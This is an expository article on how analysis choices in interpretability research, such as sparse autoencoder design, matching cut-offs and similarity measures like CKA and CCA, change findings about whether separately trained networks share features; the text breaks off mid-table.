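# Researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability: how analysis choices change findings about features shared across models

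## What universality claims say and why analysis choices matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. A recurring claim in the field, called universality, is that separately trained networks learn the same features, arrangement of features or mechanisms. To test this claim, researchers typically extract features from two or more networks and count how many match. Each step involves choices that a competent researcher could have made differently, and those choices can change the count. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, a term from psychology.

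### Activations, features and mixed neurons

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Each position in that list is a neuron. In a language model, each layer produces a separate list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. We can picture a list of d numbers as an arrow in d-dimensional space.

A feature is a direction or unit in that space that responds to a recognisable concept or pattern, such as a curved edge or a mention of Paris. A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, for example 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires that raising or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour in the matching way. A direction can respond to a concept without having this causal effect, so two careful researchers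 can count different things as features.

Neurons are harder to interpret when they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images built to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to a quality that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over many neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In InceptionV1, they found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal went into several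 neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more concepts than neurons. In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew much of the original interpretation, which he had helped to write, and attributed InceptionV1's tangled late layers to its architecture and to weak tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them.

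This dispute depends partly on what researchers measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises about twentyfold, so whether larger models are "sparser" depends on which figure a paper reports.

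### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie along directions that mix many neurons, a researcher needs a way to find those directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

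z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here z is the list of strengths, W and b are the encoder's learned weights and offsets, and σ is the function that sets most strengths to zero. The d's are the decoder's directions, c is a constant offset and ĥ is the reconstruction. The dictionary width is the number of features, normally several times the number of dimensions in h. Sparsity is how few features are active on a given input. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between h and ĥ. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual models, used dictionaries of ten thousand to a hundred thousand features, with hundreds active at a time.

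The classic version uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and trains the SAE to minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. That sum is called the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Designers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

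A toy case shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty. It has two neurons, three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no offset, and the activation h = (1.25, 1.55). The first two features together reconstruct h exactly, at strengths 1.25 and 1.55. The third alone, at strength 1.99, gives (1.194, 1.592), a squared error of 0.0049. With λ = 0.3, the exact version has a loss of 0.3 × 2.80 = 0.84, all of it from the penalty. The one-feature version has a loss of 0.0049 + 0.3 × 1.99, or about 0.60, so training favours it despite the small error. The penalty also lowers the third feature's strength from 1.99 to 1.84, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.58. Barez and colleagues describe this shrinkage, in which a clearly present feature registers too weakly, as a main reason for using other types of SAE.

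Two of those types, TopK and JumpReLU, are now common. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly; values of k between 32 and 150 are typical. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps only strengths above it, unchanged. In the toy case, suppose the encoder scores h by its overlap with each direction, which gives 1.25, 1.55 and 1.99. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third feature, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 keeps the second and third. Training would adjust the encoder to suit each rule, but the list of "active features" would still depend partly on the rule.

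No type of SAE is best for every purpose. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs gave the best reconstructions at equal sparsity, but that these gains do not reliably carry over to later uses of the features. A good reconstruction also does not prove that the dictionary is the one the model actually uses, if there is such a dictionary, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Even changing the SAE's random initialization can produce a different dictionary.

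### The universality hypothesis

Universality was the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit, in their usage, is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The idea of universality was older than their essay. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of almost any vision network trained on natural images learns the same simple edge filters, and earlier studies of "convergent learning" had found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks.

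Their own evidence was that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, both appeared in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal and wrote that they did not know whether these few low-level vision features were typical. They also recognised that correlation would not settle the question, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same pictures but are different features. A proper test would first characterise several features, then show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, recur across many models, and finally check that the same weights connect them.

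Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the universality claim, that models converge on similar algorithms even if they encode them differently, from a strong form, that their internal representations also converge. They think the weak form is better supported. Evidence for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

Whether models share features affects how much interpretability work can be reused. Explaining even one behaviour of one model is slow, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that most circuit analyses cover a single model and often a single checkpoint (a saved state from training). If features are shared, an explanation found on that model may hold for others, and a safety check built on it, such as a detector for deceptive reasoning, may need only light adaptation for the next release.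 Olah and colleagues imagined that shared features could be organised into a "periodic table of visual features". If features are not shared, they thought, interpretability would still be possible but would have to focus on a few important models and start again whenever those changed.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats generalizing across models as a sampling problem. A study examines a few models and draws a conclusion about a population, but nobody has settled what that population is or what would count as a representative sample of language models. A mistaken universality claim can therefore lead people to rely on a safety check in models where no one has tested it.

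### Three ways that choices can shape a finding

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term researcher degrees of freedom for the decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, what to exclude and which measures to combine. In interpretability, the term has a broader sense, covering any defensible choice in running or reporting a study that can change its result. Such choices can distort a literature through deliberate selection, unnoticed decisions made after seeing the data, or honest disagreement about method. These three causes should be distinguished because their remedies differ.

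Deliberate selection means running several analyses and publishing only the one that gave the desired result. A researcher might try five similarity measures on two models and report only the one with the highest score. Readers cannot detect this from the paper, because it omits the other four results.

Researchers can also let the data shape their analysis without noticing, and without trying several analyses. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a researcher who runs only one analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. They regretted the popular terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because people who know they ran a single test conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. In a universality study, a researcher might look through the unmatched features, notice that many fire on punctuation, and drop punctuation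 features as uninteresting. The rule is sensible, but the researcher may not have thought of it if those features had matched.

Honest disagreement remains even when nobody selects and nobody peeks. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles on reaction times and found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these limits is wrong. Interpretability has its own versions. Suppose five features in one dictionary have best matches in another with cosine similarities of 0.58, 0.66, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.81, where 1 means that two directions coincide. A cut-off of 0.7 makes 40% of them shared; a cut-off of 0.65 makes it 80%. (The numbers are invented, but 0.7 is a common cut-off.)

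In his own experiment, Trott studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. He first scored each head by its average attention to the previous token, then repeated the analysis after dividing that score by the head's attention to the current token. This changed the findings about where in the network such heads sit, though the findings about when in training they appear stayed qualitatively the same. The two scores were generally highly correlated, so a reader would have had little reason to expect the difference.

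This last source of variation is enough to make a finding fragile. Two laboratories could each fix their analysis in advance, follow it exactly, report everything and still publish opposite conclusions. Fixing the plan removes selection and data-led choices, but it does not show what the other defensible plan would have found. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took every option from published implementations of circuit discovery and found that one of the two most common conclusions placed a behaviour in a model's early layers, while the other placed the same behaviour in that model's late layers.

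Methods that disagree may be measuring different things, in which case neither result is fragile. For example, we shouldn't expect a study of when a component forms to agree with a study of where it sits. But this reasoning protects a published claim only if the claim is as narrow as the method behind it. The claim that two dictionaries share 40% of their features at a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7 remains true under a different cut-off because it specifies the one used, but the broader claim that the two models learn different features may not hold.

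A specification is one complete combination of analysis choices that yields one result. Changing a single choice, such as the cut-off, creates a different specification. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications, or a planned sample of them, and reports all the results. The selection of specifications also needs to be justified, because *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many alternatives or poorly justified ones can hide a meaningful effect.

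### The choices in a cross-model feature study

A typical study that compares features across models meets its choices in roughly this order:

1. The models: which families and sizes, which checkpoints, and whether to include copies that differ only in their random starting point.
2. The place to look: which layer and which component, and how to pair layers when one model is deeper than the other (by number, or by relative depth).
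3. The inputs: which texts or images, how many, and which tokens to leave out.
4. The unit of comparison: neurons, SAE features or whole layers.
5. The dictionary, if there is one: its type, width and sparsity, the data and length of its training, and how many SAE seeds to run.
6. The filters: whether to drop features that almost never fire or that fire on nearly everything, and what activation counts as firing at all.
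7. The similarity measure. Two SAEs trained on the same activations share coordinates, so their decoder directions can be compared by cosine. Separately trained models generally do not share coordinates, and researchers compare responses to the same inputs instead, either feature by feature or with a whole-layer score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).
8. The matching rule and cut-off: whether several features may claim the same partner, and how similar is similar enough.
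9. The null baseline, which is the score the measure gives when there is no relationship to find: shuffled pairings, for example, or an untrained network.
10. The summary and the verdict: a mean similarity or a share of matched features, and how high it must be before the word "universal" applies.

Two options at each of the ten steps would give 1,024 specifications, and three would give 59,049. Some combinations make no sense and can be excluded, such as those that specify a dictionary width in a study that compares neurons. The rest differ greatly in how much computation they need. Trying another cut-off takes seconds once the similarities have been computed, whereas trying another width or seed means training a new dictionary.

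## Stating a universality claim so that it could turn out false

Whether any of these choices is good depends on the claim being tested. "Models share features" is too vague to test because it covers at least five claims, some of which can be true of a pair of models while others are false.

### Five things that "sharing features" can mean

Suppose we run the same inputs through networks A and B and record the activations at one layer of each. A report that they share features could mean any of the following:

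1. The same units: each neuron in A has a partner in B that responds identically, so the layers differ only in the order of their neurons.
2. The same feature directions: each feature in A has a partner in B with the same strength on every input, though the two networks may build it from different mixtures of neurons.
3. The same span: the strengths of B's features are weighted sums of the strengths of A's, and vice versa, though no single feature need have a partner.
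4. The same neighbourhoods: the inputs that lie closest together in A also lie closest together in B.
5. The same algorithm: both networks go through the same steps to reach their answers.

If we count each neuron as a feature, two networks with the same units have the same feature directions, and two networks with the same feature directions have the same span. Neither converse holds. If network A has a neuron for cars while network B represents cars as 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another, the networks share a feature but not a unit. Two dictionaries can also span the same space without sharing any features. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary could be the coordinate axes and the other (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). If feature strengths can be positive or negative, both dictionaries reproduce any activation exactly. But every cosine between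 them is 0.5 or −0.5, so a cut-off of 0.7 finds no matches. Researchers who write of "analogous feature spaces" are making this looser kind of claim, about the space as a whole rather than its individual features.

Neighbourhoods can differ even when spans match, because the span does not fix the distances between inputs. Suppose A places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and B triples the first coordinate of each. The span is the same, but the first input's nearest neighbour is the second input in A and the third in B. Neighbourhoods can also match when spans differ. Inputs spaced evenly along a straight line have the same nearest neighbours as inputs spaced evenly along a half-circle, though the line takes up one dimension and the half-circle takes up two.

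Two networks can also have similar representations without computing similar functions, and the reverse. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by analysing two-layer networks with no non-linear step, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. If we replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, the output stays exactly the same, but which inputs have similar hidden activations can change considerably. This freedom to change the representation is limited, because networks that tolerate noise in their parameters have to use representations specific to the task.

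Small networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock face) can have matching features but different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two solutions that both start by embedding a and b as points on a circle. The "Clock" solution then multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, which gives the point for a + b. The "Pizza" solution averages the two points, which lands inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice that contains the average. A study that compared only the embeddings would find that the two networks match and would miss the difference in the next step.

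Whether two algorithms are the same depends in turn on how much detail we include. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of a model with the same interpretation by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. They then check whether representational similarity can be used to distinguish these variants from a second model. The score is 1 if the variants cannot be distinguished from the second model and 0 if they always can.

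They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, using six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group but 0.01 against the counting ones. Whether the four sorting networks share an algorithm depends on whether "sort, then check" counts as one algorithm or as different algorithms for different sort directions.

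### What the claim has to specify

A universality claim that could turn out false needs to specify a quantity, a population of models, a layer, a set of inputs and a value that would count against it. Here is an invented example: "Among Pythia-160M models trained on the same data from different seeds, at least 60% of one model's middle-layer SAE features have activations that correlate above 0.7 with those of a feature in another model on English web text. A confidence interval entirely below 40% would count against this claim." Readers then know in advance that an estimate of 50% would leave the matter open.

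A universality claim needs to define its quantity precisely, because even "the share of features that match" can have two values. If each feature in a dictionary of 1,000 matches a different feature in a dictionary of 10,000, the share is 100% of the smaller dictionary but 10% of the larger. Mean similarity is a third quantity, and it could rise while both shares fell.

The population of models is harder to specify. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so a universality claim should say which of the three may vary. Varying only the seed shows whether a finding survives a new random start, but not whether it survives new data. Averaging over seeds also involves a decision about what needs explaining, because, as *Position* points out, it treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. The same paper notes that claims about "language models"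 usually rest on models trained mostly on English.

The number of models tested also limits the claim. If a feature occurs in a proportion p of the population of models, the chance of finding it in all n independently trained models is pⁿ. With four models, this chance is at least one in twenty for any p above 47%, so finding the feature in all four is compatible with half the population lacking it. The threshold rises to 72% with nine models and 94% with fifty.

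### Axes of correspondence

Even with a fixed population, researchers need to say in what respect components of different models correspond, because a claim can hold in one respect and fail in another. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", borrowing an idea from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across brains that are never wired identically. Components may match in function (what they do), position (the same layer or relative depth), development (when in training they appear), relation to other components, or configuration (the region of weight or activation space they occupy).

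The previous-token heads in Trott's experiment are an example. In all four sizes of Pythia, they appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention over training. Their position was much less regular, and in the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so his study does not test the functional axis.

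Trott thinks that function is probably the only necessary axis, but that agreement on other axes gives us more reason to regard two circuits as the same. He also considers the objection that automated tools could soon analyse each new model from scratch, making generalization unnecessary, and replies that we would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another.

The most practical objection is that few developers release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott concedes this and adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers chose which ones to build for research and commercial reasons. He replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, that Pythia and OLMo 2 already allow some of this work, and that a study of position needs no checkpoints. This is a good defence of studying generalization,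 but it does not widen the population of models that the evidence covers. Results from nine seeds of Pythia support a claim about Pythia, and extending that claim to commercial models requires a further argument.

### How small networks combine permutations

A dispute about very small networks shows that whether universality holds can depend on the level of description. Each network receives two shuffles of five cards, a and b, and has to name the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as the two combined. The 120 possible shuffles form a group called S₅.

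*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks using representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles. Irreducible representations cannot be split into smaller ones, and S₅ has six besides the trivial one. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and keeping only that part cut the test loss by 70%.

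Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 seeds on S₅, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in how many. They took this as evidence for the weak form of universality, in which networks share an algorithm, and against the strong form, in which they share the same features.

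In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for S₅ and the larger group S₆ but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share a property, such as sending card 1 to place 3.

In one of their examples, a pair of neurons checks whether the combined shuffle sends card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle sends card 1 to some place k, and the second moves the card in some place m to place 5, so the combined shuffle sends card 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. The network assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places and subtracts the number for m from the number for k. The difference is zero only when k = m. One ReLU neuron fires when the difference is positive, a second with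 the signs reversed fires when it is negative, and either one firing rules out place 5. Enough of these checks leave only one possible answer.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. Removing every neuron that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S₅ networks. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well.

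The choice of description also affects the count of shared circuits. Neurons tied to one ten-member subgroup concentrated on one representation in some runs and a different one in other runs. Counting by representation would give two circuits, but Stander and colleagues found that the two behave identically and counted them as one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Neither property implies the other. The trace of a representation can use a single irreducible representation without being constant on cosets. A function that equals 1 when card 1 goes to place 5 and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets, but it mixes the trivial representation with another. The neurons in the card example have both properties. Their response to each shuffle depends only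 on one card or place, and the trivial representation drops out because the five numbers add up to zero. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties is what they call a projected ρ-set, a form that comes from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange.

This settles what individual neurons do, but not how they work together. To test how they do, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than checking every input. They ran these programs on 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, but many of the networks that failed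 did depart from the proposed circuit. The claim that every network has neurons with both properties therefore held for all the networks they examined, but the claim that every network uses the ρ-set circuit did not.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal tests on a network that the coset explanation could not fit. The interventions had effects in the same direction as before, so the original test results were weak evidence for that explanation.

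Later work made the universality claim at other levels of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat Clock and Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each neuron responds to a set of neighbouring answers and the overlap of these sets identifies the correct one. A loose enough description would fit any network that gets the answers right, but theirs also predicts that the number of distinct frequencies in the neurons' wave-like responses grows only logarithmically with p, and their experiments confirmed this.

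He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, instead made the claim about a distribution. For a simplified network trained on the full table of answers, they proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). If the order of combination does not matter, as in modular addition, the random starting point decides which one, and all the non-trivial ones are equally likely. We can therefore predict how often each outcome will occur across neurons and seeds, though not which one a given neuron will learn. In S₅, where order does matter, some representations are more common than others. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons each representation requires. A complete circuit for the "standard" representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one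 for another representation of the same dimension needs 100.

### The auditability proposal

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute. They present it as two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other until a third showed both to be partly right, and they blame methodological inconsistencies for making the results hard to compare. That diagnosis is only partly right. The two teams used the same task and architecture, and differed mainly in which property of the neurons they described and what they inferred from it about the whole circuit.

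As a remedy, Lan and colleagues propose continuous review alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running every method on a null baseline. The system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that it can warn everyone following a claim when one of its assumptions fails. Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to find standards restrictive, and reply that the guidelines should set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision.

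The platform had no users when they wrote, and they acknowledge that it would depend on active participation. The record of dependencies looks like the most useful part for universality claims. If Chughtai's and Stander's teams had entered "each neuron uses one representation" and "each neuron is constant on cosets" separately from their claims about the algorithm, readers could have seen that the two observations were compatible. Finding the structure that connects them would still have taken the mathematical work that Wu and colleagues did.

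## Choosing a measure of similarity between representations

A claim about two networks' spans or neighbourhoods concerns whole layers, so testing it requires a formula that turns two sets of activations into one score. The popular formulas often disagree. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) noted in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that these formulas disagreed even on whether deep networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations. Two formulas can disagree without either being wrong, because they are insensitive to different changes in a representation.

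### The formulas

Let X be the table of one layer's activations in the first network, with a row for each of m inputs and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second network. We subtract each column's mean from its entries. We write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

Linear CKA compares which inputs the two networks treat as alike. The table K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and L = YYᵀ holds the same for the second network. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

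CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The similarity measure ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating either set of activations or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the measure's value, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Kernel CKA replaces the dot products with another similarity score, usually exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. We then subtract the row and column means from both tables, add back the overall mean, and take the cosine as before. The result approaches linear CKA when the width σ is large and depends mainly on inputs with nearby activations when σ is small. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used a width of 0.2 for its local measure because the results at 0.4 correlated strongly with those of linear CKA. Rotation doesn't change kernel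 CKA, but uniform scaling does unless σ scales with the distances.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted mixture of X's neurons and the weighted mixture of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations, where p is the number of dimensions in the smaller layer:

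mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Any invertible linear map leaves this score unchanged, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. This makes CCA sensitive to noise in directions that hardly vary. SVCCA therefore keeps only the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) before applying CCA:

SVCCA = mean CCA of XP and YQ

The columns of P and Q are the components kept from each layer. SVCCA chooses these components by variance, so only rotation and uniform scaling are sure to leave its result unchanged. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activations.

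Procrustes distance measures what remains after we rotate one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

Here R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If we first scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, then d² = 2 − 2s, where s = ‖XᵀY‖* is a similarity between 0 and 1. Rotating either representation leaves the distance unchanged, and because of the normalisation, so does uniformly rescaling it. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) places this distance in a family whose members differ in the alignments they allow. The strictest member only allows neurons to be reordered. A looser one, closely related to CCA, first gives every direction the same variance.

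Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in the other:

RSA = correlation of dˣᵢⱼ with dʸᵢⱼ over all pairs i < j

The score computed from Euclidean distances and a rank correlation stays the same under rotation, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Many studies instead define distance as one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations. Rotation can then change the score, because that correlation depends on each input's average activation over neurons.

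Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the average share of neighbours that an input has in common in the two networks, where N(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i:

mKNN = (1/mk) × sum over i of |Nˣ(i) ∩ Nʸ(i)|

Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change a similarity measure based on each input's k nearest neighbours. Neither does any distortion that keeps those neighbours the same, however much it alters the longer distances.

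### One pair of networks with scores of 0.91 and 0.09

Suppose two networks share one direction of variance 10, and each also has ten directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. If we divide each matrix product by the number of inputs, XᵀX has one 10 and ten 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(100 + 10) = √110. YᵀY has the same norm. XᵀY has a single non-zero entry, 10, for the shared direction. Linear CKA is therefore 10² / (√110 × √110) = 100/110, or about 0.91. The canonical correlations are 1 for the shared direction and 0 for the other ten, so their mean is 1/11, or about 0.09.

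Both calculations are correct. The difference comes from how much each measure counts a direction:

| Measure | Weight of a direction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | its variance squared | 100 / (100 + 10) | 0.91 |
| Procrustes similarity | its variance | 10 / (10 + 10) | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, if each direction is one neuron | the square root of its variance | 3.16 / (3.16 + 10) | 0.24 |
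| Mean CCA | the same for every direction | 1 / (1 + 10) | 0.09 |

The CKA score of 0.91 is evidence that the two networks agree on the pattern that dominates the distances between inputs, while the CCA score of 0.09 is evidence that most of each network's directions have no counterpart in the other. A paper that reported only one score could conclude that the networks had converged if it chose CKA, or that they had not if it chose CCA. Which score is more informative depends on whether the ten small directions matter to the network. CCA understates the similarity if those directions are noise, and CKA overstates it if each one represents a rare but important concept.

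SVCCA's score here ranges from 0.09 to 1, depending on how much variance the researcher keeps. Keeping 99% of the variance requires all eleven directions and gives 0.09, keeping 90% requires nine and gives 0.11, and keeping 50% leaves only the shared direction and gives 1. If the activations are Gaussian, RSA with squared distances and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives 0.91, the same as linear CKA. mKNN falls towards zero as we add inputs at a fixed k, because an input's closest neighbours must then be close to it in all eleven directions, ten of which are unrelated across the networks.

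### Which kinds of agreement imply others

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks several kinds of agreement by strength. If all the distances between inputs in one network are the same constant multiple of those in the other, linear CKA is 1. The distances are then also in the same order, so every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. However, having the same order does not guarantee a CKA of 1. Suppose a squared distance of D in one network becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, for some constant t. Long distances shrink more than short ones but the order stays the same, so mKNN and rank-based RSA are both 1 while CKA is lower.

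Shi and colleagues proved that this distortion arises in a simplified model when two networks train on different contrastive objectives, which reward placing matching inputs close together and others far apart. With enough data, all distances have the same order in both networks, but CKA settles below 1. A low CKA can therefore result from different training objectives even when both networks have learned the same relation between inputs.

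They use the ordering to explain a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. In its idealised form, the hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, but the evidence for it came from mKNN, which tests something much weaker. Later studies of similar models used other measures and reached different conclusions. One study compared minimum spanning trees (the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs) and took the overlap between trees as evidence of shared global structure. But every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeated mKNN with k = 1 and added little independent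 evidence.

High similarity scores between pairs of networks also do not show that all the networks share a feature. Suppose network A's representation varies along one direction, network C's along an unrelated one, and network B's equally along both. Linear CKA is 0.71 between A and B and 0.71 between B and C, but 0 between A and C. Williams and colleagues point out that CCA, RSA and CKA scores can violate the triangle inequality, under which two things close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Converting the CKA scores to angles of 45°, 45° and 90° restores the inequality, but A and C still have nothing in common.

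### Tests against what networks do

To find out which measures track real differences, Ding and colleagues started with two simple tests on the language model BERT. In the first, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of another trained from a different seed, and averaged the results over five pairs of networks. They expected corresponding layers to be close. But under PWCCA, the two networks' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes gave the same result when the layers within a network were four or five apart.

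The second test reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between seeds. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The PWCCA distance passed the threshold after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 75%. The Procrustes distance passed it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and the CKA distance at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. CKA responds so late because its formula squares the variances. In the eleven-direction example, deleting all ten small directions from a network removes half its variance, but the CKA between the original and what remains is still 0.95.

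They then measured how well each distance predicted differences in accuracy across many models. The results for language, as rank correlations, were:

| What varied between models | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
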